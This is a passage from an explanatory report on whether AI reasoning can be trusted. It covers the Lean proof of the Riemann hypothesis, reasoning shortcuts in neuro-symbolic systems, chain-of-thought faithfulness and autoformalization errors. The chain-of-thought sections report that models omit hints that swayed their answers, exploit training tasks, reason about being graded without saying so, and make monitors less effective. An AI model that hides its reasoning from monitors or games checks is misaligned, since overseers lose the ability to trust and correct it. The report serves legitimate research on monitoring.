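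The three results about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, have had less scrutiny because their wording is original to the release. Two of them cover only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. Both would be false if they also covered zeros with real part 0. The broader one would be false because some of the functions have infinitely many such zeros.

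The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because Mathlib already contained the zeta function. The Xena post implicitly contrasts it with a huge theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of that theorem, but understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them written by AI. The post's author had not met anybody who had carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but it doesn't rule out ones that would make it too easy to prove.

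### Certain, but not yet understood

Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero". But nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from beginning to end. Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, partly because they reuse the ideas in one proof to find others. Maier reports that Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester was more surprised by the 250,000 pages than by the announcement.

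Others had complained about the wider trend before the release. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large effort to put mathematics into formal language, as long as it is coordinated and done well. They are all Lean users and developers, and they worry about calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They think a poorly done effort would waste resources at best, and would more likely do lasting damage.

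Another complaint is that a Lean proof may not match the written proof it accompanies. In September, OpenAI released a Lean proof with its paper proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. An AI asked to translate a written proof can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The kernel's check still establishes the theorem, but it is no evidence that the written argument works. Someone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

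The fourth check, whether this reasoning produced the answer, applies here too. It matters less for theorems than for loans or diagnoses, since a valid proof establishes its theorem however somebody found it. Alpöge avoided the problem by publishing no written argument, but that left people with only the Lean code to study.

Within days, mathematicians were trying to extract an explanation from the code. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three stages. It starts from a weighted sum over the primes, minus its expected value:

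- The first stage uses deep results from number theory to put a ceiling on that difference throughout certain long stretches, as far along the number line as one likes.
- The second shows that a zero with real part greater than ½ would leave a trace in those stretches that the ceiling rules out.
- The third uses the symmetry of the zeros around ½ to rule out any on the other side, apart from the trivial ones.

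Most of the difficulty lies in the first stage. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a much fuller account, a 265-page draft that Rubinstein (2026) wrote with the help of several AI models two days after the release. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and explains how that inequality would follow from thirteen further statements. But it does not prove any of the thirteen outright, and it still relies on the Lean code for part of the argument. A reader can therefore follow the outline of the proof but not yet all of the reasoning.

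Other guides are rougher. For example, pengowray's *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* maps all 175,187 files by area of mathematics, using a program to guess each file's area. A language model that read the files assigned the same area only about half the time.

### The shorter version

Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify the argument massively, and a much shorter version appeared almost at once. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted *grh-lean*, a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original's length. A day later, Rubinstein reported that this edition had passed every check, including a five-hour run in which all six kernels accepted it.

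Another edition, written for human readers, has about 300,000 lines. Making the proof readable evidently took about four times as many lines as making it compact. Length is therefore a poor measure of how hard a proof is to understand, although nobody could have been expected to read the original 17 million lines. The readable edition is still more than half as long as the formal Kepler proof.

Artificial Wasteland quotes the steps for trusting the result from the README file that comes with the shorter proof. The steps are to read the statements and the list of axioms, then build the files or replay the checks, and they don't include reading the proof itself.

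Even the statements need some care when the proof changes. Their text is the same in both versions, but the versions use different releases of Mathlib, which defines the terms. Sutherland compared the two and found that the top-level definitions were identical, but some of the definitions they rely on had changed. He noted that nobody had formally checked that the two were equivalent.

### Two proofs that people followed

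Two other AI proofs from the same autumn also have Lean certificates, and people understood them much sooner. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z", each with at most three parts. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, or about a trillion for 40 variables. Some methods avoid trying them all, but the hypothesis was that every method would still take time that grows exponentially with n.

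OpenAI published its AI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October 2026. Anthropic posted another, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core method without human input. Here 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Simplifying a proof usually requires seeing which parts are necessary, so these proofs are better evidence of understanding than a certificate is.

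The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies, roughly, that on most random inputs a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. In early November, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

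A proof certified by Lean can evidently still be readable. The experts who understood the Aaronson-Ambainis argument can also explain it to others and judge where else its ideas might apply. The Riemann proof is harder to understand because it is very long, draws on many areas of mathematics and came out before anybody had written it up for people. Alpöge says he intends to do his best to understand it and then "to write it properly".

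## A neural network that reads digits joined to a program that adds them

Anyone unsure what a symbol means in a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis can look up its definition. In many neuro-symbolic systems, some symbols have no written definition, because a neural network learns when to apply them. A programmer may write a rule about red lights, but training determines which inputs the network classifies as red lights.

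Researchers often study such systems with a simple test. A network reads two handwritten digits, and a program adds them. The training data includes the correct sum for each pair, but not labels for the individual digits.

### How a wrong sum corrects the network

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced a programming language for building systems of this kind. The addition program needs one rule, which in plain notation is:

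addition(X, Y, Z) if digit(X, A) and digit(Y, B) and Z = A + B

X and Y are images, A and B are digits, and Z is the sum. The programmer writes this rule, and the network supplies "digit". For each image it gives ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. To find the probability of a sum s, the program takes every pair of digits that adds up to s, multiplies their probabilities and totals the results:

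P(s) = Σ p₁(a) × p₂(b), over all pairs with a + b = s

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) gives an example in which the first image shows a 0 and the second a 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being 0 and 0.1 of being 1. For the second image, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. The digits add up to 1 if they are 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, so the probability of that sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5.

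The training label says that the sum is 1, so this probability should be higher. The formula shows which changes would help most. Raising the first image's probability of being 0 by 0.01 adds 0.006 to the total, while raising its probability of being 1 by the same amount adds only 0.002. Training therefore pushes the network mainly towards reading the first image as 0. The chain rule of calculus carries this correction back to each weight θ in the network:

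∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂P × Σ (∂P/∂pᵢ × ∂pᵢ/∂θ)

L is the error, P is the probability of the correct sum and the pᵢ are the network's digit probabilities. The program works out how P depends on the pᵢ, and the rest is ordinary neural network training. If two images add up to 1, the sum doesn't show which image is the 0, but over thousands of different pairs the network has to find readings that fit all the sums.

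### Less data and readable steps

The 2019 account compares DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that looks at both images and picks one of the 19 possible sums. These are the percentages of correct sums on new images:

| Training pairs | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| 3,000 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| 300 | 23.6 | 67.2 |

DeepProbLog needs less data because its network only has to recognise ten digits, whereas the ordinary network has to learn 100 combinations. But with 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's results varied widely from run to run.

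The digit reader also works in other programs. Manhaeve and colleagues changed a few lines so that the program added longer numbers, and the network needed no further training. Programmers can also add rules that state what they know about the data. When the researchers replaced 80% of the training sums with random numbers, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 9%. A DeepProbLog program with a rule that allowed for some sums being random still got 73% right, and it correctly estimated that about 80% of the training sums were random.

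A user can also see the steps. If the system answers 8, it can show that it read a 3 and a 5 and added them, while the ordinary network outputs only the 8.

### Right sums from wrong digits

Suppose the training images show only two combinations, a 2 with a 5 (sum 7) and a 3 with a 5 (sum 8). The network might learn to read 2 as 1, 3 as 2 and 5 as 6. The combined system would still get every training sum right, because 1 + 6 = 7 and 2 + 6 = 8. But given a 2 and a 3, it would answer 3 instead of 5.

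The system's explanation is "1 plus 2 is 3". It passes the last two of the four checks, because the arithmetic is valid and the explanation is faithful, since the network did output 1 and 2 and the program did add them. It fails the first two, because its premises are false (neither digit is in the images) and its "2" is not what a reader means by 2.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define this kind of failure, a reasoning shortcut, as a way of reading the inputs that fits the training answers as well as possible but gives the concepts the wrong meanings. "Concepts" here are the symbols that the network passes to the rules, such as digits or red lights. In the example, eight readings fit the training sums:

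| Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 5 | Answer to 2 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 15 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 13 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Only the sixth row is correct, but the training sums do not favour it over the others. Adding more images of the same two combinations would not help.

The original developers had already encountered the problem in their 2019 experiments. In one, each example had three images, the third showing the sum of the first two. The network soon learned to read every digit as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. In another, each picture showed two coins, and the label indicated only whether they had landed the same way up. Over 100 training runs, the networks learned the intended reading 11 times and another that fit the labels, such as swapping heads and tails, 33 times.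 In the other 56 runs, they did not solve the task.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), an overview of this research, connects shortcuts to an older question about how symbols get their meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad distinguished discrimination from identification. A system discriminates if it gives different symbols to different kinds of thing, such as horses and cats. It identifies them only if its symbol for horses is the one that means "horse". The network that reads 2, 3 and 5 as 1, 2 and 6 discriminates perfectly but identifies none of them. People easily overlook this because programmers ordinarily name a symbol for its use, whereas here the programmer chose the name but training determined the use.

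### When shortcuts arise

The number of shortcuts can be worked out before anybody trains a network. In the overview's version, the formula is:

shortcuts = (number of maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

Here g is the true set of concepts in a training example, α is a way of replacing them with other concepts, and β is the program that derives the answer. The formula counts the replacements that never change a training answer, then subtracts one for the correct reading. In the digit example it gives 8 − 1 = 7. It counts only definite readings, though where two of them fit, blends of the two can fit too.

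The 2023 paper identifies four things that affect the count, one of which is the rules. If different concepts lead to the same answer, you can't tell from the answer which one was present. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind. For example, the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" has the same effect if the two concepts are swapped.

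The range of training examples also matters. Adding one combination to the digit example, two 5s with the sum 10, would remove all seven shortcuts, because the network has to read both 5s the same way and 5 is the only digit that gives 10 when added to itself.

Whether the network learns a shortcut also depends on its design. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on all 100 pairs of digits but let the network see both images at once. Of the DeepProbLog models that fitted the training data almost perfectly, 97% had learned a shortcut. Such a network can, for instance, swap the two digits without changing the sum. When the network had to read each image separately, none of the models learned a shortcut. The original DeepProbLog network also read each image separately, so its good results on addition were genuine.

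The last factor is what training rewards. If it rewards only correct answers, a network gains nothing from using the right concepts.

### Driving by the rules with the wrong concepts

The 2023 paper also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam scenes. The network had to recognise 21 concepts, such as obstacles and a clear road. Rules then determined which of four actions were allowed: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The system could not break these rules, so it could not, for example, choose both to stop and to move forward.

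The table gives F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false detections. A perfect score is 100.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Correct actions, with a reward for using a wider range of concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Correct actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The system trained only on actions was slightly better at choosing actions than the one also trained on concept labels, but much worse at identifying concepts. For some actions, it assigned the same concepts to every scene, whatever was on the road. Shortcuts probably don't explain all the errors, because even with labels the concept score reached only about 60. Some of the labels were also poor, especially those relevant to turning left.

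Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simplified version of the task, in which a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If its network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, the car still stops every time, but its explanation, "I stopped because of a red light", is wrong when there was only a pedestrian. If an engineer then moves the same network to an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will report a pedestrian as a red light and drive on during an emergency.

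The ambulance is a thought experiment, but the rules that people reuse this way are often safety rules. Formal verification might not catch the mistake. An engineer could validly prove that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is true, even if the symbol stays false when a person steps into the road.

Stan and colleagues recommend that researchers report faithfulness and obedience to the rules alongside accuracy. The car with the shortcut would do well on all three in ordinary traffic, so researchers also need to compare its concepts with what is in the scene. According to the overview, shortcuts do no harm if people only want correct actions in familiar conditions, but they matter when somebody relies on the explanation or uses the concepts for a new task.

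### Labels for the concepts

The direct remedy is to label some of the concepts for the network. In the small digit example, labelling the 5s would be enough, because the sums would then determine the 2s and 3s. In the coin experiment, ten pictures with an extra label raised the share of runs that reached the intended reading from 11% to 92%.

Harder tasks can need far more labels. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. Labeling a few concepts may also fail to teach a system the others. In another test from the 2023 paper, training covered only 16 of the 100 digit combinations, and three kinds of neuro-symbolic system all scored below 1 out of 100 on the digits, despite scoring 85 to 99 on the sums. Digit labels alone raised only one of the three digit scores above 1, to 21.5. Combining the labels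 with a reward for using a wider range of digits raised the three scores to 88, 99 and 42.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a method that needs fewer labels. People label a few typical examples of each concept, and the network classifies a new image by how close it is to those examples in the network's internal representation. This works well if each concept forms its own cluster there. According to the overview, the method removed every shortcut in tests with digits and geometric shapes, but neither it nor full concept labelling removed every shortcut on the driving scenes.

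Methods that need no labels take even less work but are less reliable. One requires the network to redraw each image from its concepts, which stops it from using one symbol for two different digits. In the digit example, this would rule out only one of the seven shortcuts, the one that reads both 3 and 5 as 4. *Right for the Right Reasons* reports that several methods of this kind fail on harder tests.

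### More tasks and better rules

Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. If it also has to predict the product of the two digits, all seven shortcuts in the example disappear. For instance, reading 2 as 5 and 5 as 2 still gives the right product for the first combination, 10, but the network must then read 3 as 6 to keep the sums correct, and 6 × 2 is 12, not 15.

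Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a small set of digit combinations. Systems trained on sums alone scored about 0 on the digits, and those trained on products alone scored between 38 and 78. Systems trained on both scored between 98 and 100.

The second task has to be well chosen, because asking which digit is larger would leave two of the seven shortcuts in place, including the one that reads 2, 3 and 5 as 1, 2 and 6. Each extra task also needs its own labels, and it is often unclear which task would help. Driving, for example, has no obvious equivalent of multiplication.

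Sometimes people can improve the rules instead. For example, a programmer could add a rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If the training data includes pedestrians crossing in front of green lights, the network can no longer label those pedestrians as red lights. This fix is easy when somebody knows the missing rule, but there is nothing to add to the rules of arithmetic.

A better connection between the network and the rules might also help. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints together in one matrix and report that such design choices play a critical role. The overview, however, shows that every design that applies the same rules to the same possible readings has the same definite shortcuts. These findings are compatible, because a design can make a network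 less likely to learn a shortcut without removing it.

### Models that signal doubt

People who can't remove a shortcut can still try to find out which concepts it affects. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) trains several networks on the same task and rewards them for disagreeing about the concepts while getting the answers right. One network might label both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, while another labels both as pedestrians. Averaging their predictions gives each of these two concepts a probability of 0.5. All the networks agree on green lights, so the average prediction for those stays confident.

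A single network of the usual kind can't express this doubt properly, because it assigns each concept a probability independently of the others. For example, a system that has to say whether two digits are different may see a 0 and a 1 but be unsure whether to call them 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. If it gives each image an even chance of being either digit, half of the probability falls on 0 and 0 or 1 and 1, which give the wrong answer. With several networks, each can give one consistent reading.

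The method doesn't correct any concepts, and it requires training perhaps five to ten networks. But it needs no concept labels, and it shows people where labels would be most useful. A newer method, NeSyDM (2026), gets similar or better results with a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so later choices can depend on earlier ones.

A warning that the car can't tell pedestrians from red lights would be much more useful to an engineer about to reuse the network in an ambulance than to a driver, who would still have to know what to do with it.

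### Learned rules and large pretrained models

All of these remedies assume that people wrote the rules. A system that learns both its rules and its concepts can get both wrong and still give correct answers in training. The overview's example is a system that must determine whether the sum of two digits is odd (1) or even (0). It might read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and learn to subtract the second from the first. This works for two even digits, for two odd ones and for an odd digit followed by an even one. For an even digit followed by an odd one, the system gives −1, but training won't correct this error if it never includes such a pair. Concept labels can correct how the system reads digits without correcting its rule.

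Large pretrained models could make some of this work unnecessary. They have learned from huge numbers of images with human-written captions, so they have probably already learned to tell pedestrians from red lights. A developer could use such a model to recognise the concepts, or to label training data for a smaller network. The overview considers this plausible but cites studies from 2025 in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. Models have improved since then and probably make fewer of these mistakes now.

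Large pretrained models can also produce a failure similar to a reasoning shortcut. Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, favour building neuro-symbolic systems on these models. But they found that a language model asked to name the concepts in a task and write a program that uses them sometimes invents concepts that don't match the input, even though the program gets the right answers. They call these symbol hallucinations. It isn't yet known whether these are reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because the model writes its own program and there is no fixed set of rules from which to count the alternatives.

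## The reasoning that language models write out

Language models seem to offer an easier way to get readable reasons than joining a network to a program, because they are learned systems that can explain their answers in ordinary language. Today's strongest models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text gives a model's real reasons, people can follow them without understanding the numbers inside the network. The bank could then let the loan applicant read the text, and the case for adding a symbolic part would be much weaker.

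### How writing helps a model reach an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Asked for 17 × 24, it might write "17 × 20 = 340", then "17 × 4 = 68", then "340 + 68 = 408". By the last step, 340 and 68 are already in the text, so the model doesn't have to compute them again.

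Nearly all leading models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which information for each token passes up through a fixed stack of layers and cannot go back down. A result from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only if the model writes it as a token, which it then reads as input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory.

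But a model also does a lot of computation inside its layers that doesn't appear in the text. It may answer an easy question there and then write a justification that had no effect on the answer. Developers train reasoning models, the kind that write long chains of thought, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that this puts little pressure on the text to look good. It also doesn't reward the model for giving all its reasons. A model assessing the loan applicant could write that two missed payments justify a refusal, when a remark elsewhere in her file was the deciding factor. Every step might follow, but the explanation would fail the fourth check, which is whether this reasoning produced the answer.

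### Planted hints

To test whether written reasoning reveals what influenced a model's answer, researchers plant a cue that they know will sway the model and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, before today's reasoning models existed, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts with misleading cues, such as examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues systematically changed the models' answers but that the written reasoning never mentioned them.

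Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested the same idea on reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

Young then ran a similar experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. One hint, which only reordered the options, rarely worked. The other five changed the answer about a third of the time:

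| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's data lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size made little difference.

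These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed between the studies. Young also tried a second method, which first searched for keywords and then used a panel of models to judge only the remaining cases. For the professor hint, this gave 97% instead of 54%, probably because it counted any mention of the professor, even if the text then gave other reasons for the answer.

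*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports a much lower figure, with models mentioning a planted hint in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials. They nearly always answered yes when asked afterwards whether they had noticed it. But the figure includes trials in which the hint did not influence the answer, so there was little reason to mention it.

People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of 10,506 influenced cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Young describes this as models suppressing what they know. A simpler explanation for some of it is that the prompt called for one answer, not for an account of how the model chose it. Either way, the applicant would need to see the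 chain of thought, which companies often withhold. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returns its reasoning in encrypted form, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro provide only summaries.

### When a model has to think in writing

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accept that chains of thought are incomplete but argue that they can still help catch misbehaviour. They propose an automated monitor that reads the text and flags anything suspicious, so that people can block the action or look more closely. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have often written things like "Let's hack" first. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

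Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why relevant reasoning might show up in the text. A model may need to write out its reasoning to succeed at a task, or it may just tend to. Most tests of faithfulness use simple questions and don't separate these two cases. Copying an answer from a hint takes no working memory, so the hint experiments provide little evidence about a task that needs fifty dependent steps, such as planning a complicated fraud. On a task like that, a model has to write out some of its reasoning, but people might not be able to understand it, and the incriminating part could still be missing.

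Korbak and colleagues warn that even this partial visibility could disappear. More training on final answers alone might make the text drift away from readable English. Rewarding models for reasoning that looks good might make the text a less accurate account of how the model reached its answer, and new designs might let models do long reasoning internally. They ask developers to measure how well a monitor can tell from the text what a model is doing (its "monitorability") and to publish the results.

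OpenAI has since published such results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In its tests, a second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and answers questions about what the first model did, such as whether a planted hint affected its answer. Monitors did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when both models wrote about the same amount.

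In two others it did not. One used health questions, and the hint shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning contained a justification that looked independent of the hint. Turpin and colleagues had found the same pattern three years earlier. However, Astra's final answers to the same questions disclosed use of the hint more often than its predecessor's final answers did.

Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that models may now manage tasks about ten times as long as before without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would take. Fewer tasks now require a model to write anything down, which weakens the more reliable of the two reasons for trusting the text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper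 that asked developers to report such changes.

Other models show problems similar to Astra's. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model often reasons about being graded and doesn't always put this into words. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the trend to continue as models become more capable, though the paper relies on indirect measures. The decline may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues rewarded reasoning that carries more information about the output, which restored much of the monitorability that earlier training had destroyed.

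### Whether the reasons withstand questioning

A chain of thought could describe a model's reasoning perfectly and still contain bad reasons. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tests how well models can defend their reasons. It uses 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, so a model cannot score well just by reaching the right verdict.

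The test has four phases. First, the researchers collect a model's verdict, the reasoning it wrote beforehand and the justification it gives the reader. Next, a judge model identifies the kind of argument in each text, using a catalogue by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. Each kind comes with critical questions. If a model argues that a doctor should lie because the truth would cause a panic, the judge's questions might be how likely a panic is and what else the lie would lead to. The model then answers the questions. Finally, two judge models score the defence on whether its claims are reasonable to believe, whether they are relevant to the conclusion and whether they give enough reason to accept it.

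All nine models tested had high average scores, between 0.71 and 0.89 out of 1. A defence failed if it got the lowest mark on any criterion. Seven models failed between 1% and 13% of the time, but Llama 3.3 failed 50.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 54.8%. Two of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also served as the judges. GPT-5.4 had the lowest failure rate and Claude the highest, but the two largely agreed about Claude's failures. Some of their disagreement about Llama's scores arose because Llama often didn't follow the required answer format.

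Defences usually failed because the model had weakened its claim under questioning, without withdrawing it, and so no longer gave enough reason for its verdict. They rarely failed because the claims were unreasonable or irrelevant, and only 2.1% of defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't distinguish evasion from a sensible concession. In a real dispute, a person affected by the decision might welcome the concession.

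The models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than the justification they gave the reader. The largest gap on any criterion was 0.037 out of 1, possibly in part because models defending their reasoning could see both texts. More importantly, in at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model whose reasoning could be scored used a different kind of argument in its justification than in its reasoning. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications. Some of this difference could be due to inconsistent judging, but a person who reads only the justification may get the wrong idea of what the model weighed.

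This kind of questioning helps with the first and third of the four checks, because it tests the premises and whether they support the conclusion. It can't show whether the argument produced the verdict, since a model could give a good defense of a reason that played no part in its decision.

### Translating the reasons into logic

Another drawback of ordinary language is that no program can check it the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. One symbolic remedy is to have the model translate a question, its own reasoning or a written policy into formal logic, a step researchers call autoformalization. A program called a solver then works out what follows from the formal statements.

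Young describes an early version by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into a program and running the program produces the answer. The program faithfully explains how the system got from that translation to the answer. But if a solver only checks reasoning that a model has already written, it can confirm that the argument is valid but not that the model used it to reach its answer. Young adds that the approach doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can put into symbols.

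The weak point is the translation. Suppose a company's travel policy says:

Staff may fly business class only if the flight is longer than six hours.

Ana's flight takes eight hours. Does it follow that she may fly business class? It doesn't, because the policy sets a minimum and there may be other conditions, such as her manager's approval. A correct translation, with → for "if … then", is:

for all x: business(x) → long(x)

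long(Ana)

Here business(x) means that x may fly business class, and long(x) that x's flight is longer than six hours. From these two statements, a solver can derive neither business(Ana) nor its opposite, so it reports that the answer is unknown. Now suppose the language model gets the first statement backwards:

for all x: long(x) → business(x)

The solver substitutes Ana for x and, because long(Ana) is true, derives business(Ana). It reports that Ana may fly business class. This answer is wrong, even though the solver made no mistake and can supply a valid proof.

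The reversed rule differs from the policy in two of the four possible situations:

| Longer than six hours? | Business class allowed? | Fits the policy | Fits the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a translation sound if it admits only what the user intends, and complete if it admits everything the user intends. The third row shows that the reversed rule is unsound, because the rule would let somebody fly business class on a two-hour flight. The second row shows that it is also incomplete. A program can't make this comparison alone, because only the user knows what the original sentence was supposed to mean.

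People also reverse conditionals. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) includes this mistake in its list of errors, citing a 2008 study of 604,000 wrong translations by students. Language models have also dropped "for all" or added a premise that wasn't in the text, according to *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026). If a model writes "like" in one statement and "likes" in another, the solver treats them as unrelated and may miss a conclusion that should follow.

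### How often translations go wrong

An automated judge can make translations look much better than they are. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reran an evaluation in which a language model had judged 97% of the translations correct. When the researchers checked the translations by hand, only 67% were correct, so the judge had approved most of the wrong ones. Today's models probably translate and judge better, but a high score still means little until people have checked the judge's decisions.

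*Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined 145 translations into Lean, produced by seven systems, that an evaluation had rejected. It classified 132 of them (91%) as real translation errors. Many were obvious to anyone who read them. Some statements were true whatever the facts, and others were trivially true because nothing could satisfy their conditions. The 91% applies only to rejected translations, and the study did not measure how often the newer systems go wrong overall.

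Translating formal rules back into ordinary language can help people find such errors. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) does this with an airline's rules, which a program then enforces on an AI agent. The system first splits the policy into numbered requirements, so that people can see whether each one has a formal rule. A language model that hasn't seen the original wording then describes each rule in English, and the system compares the description with the requirement. For the reversed travel rule, the model might write "anyone whose flight is longer than six hours may fly business class", and a careful reader would notice that "only" is missing.

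The airline system also compares the formal rules' decisions with those of a language model that reads the original policy. This can reveal discrepancies, but if both models misread a sentence in the same way, their decisions will agree and still be wrong.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests back-translation on rules about who may see which data. The researchers planted 120 errors, each granting access to something broader than the sentence allowed, such as a whole patient record instead of one item in it. They also ran the check on 610 correct rules to count false alarms. Deciding which translations are correct is difficult because a sentence can often be formalised in more than one acceptable way. Even two people who independently labelled the sentences by type of rule did not always agree.

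## A formal model of people and machines reasoning together in dialogue

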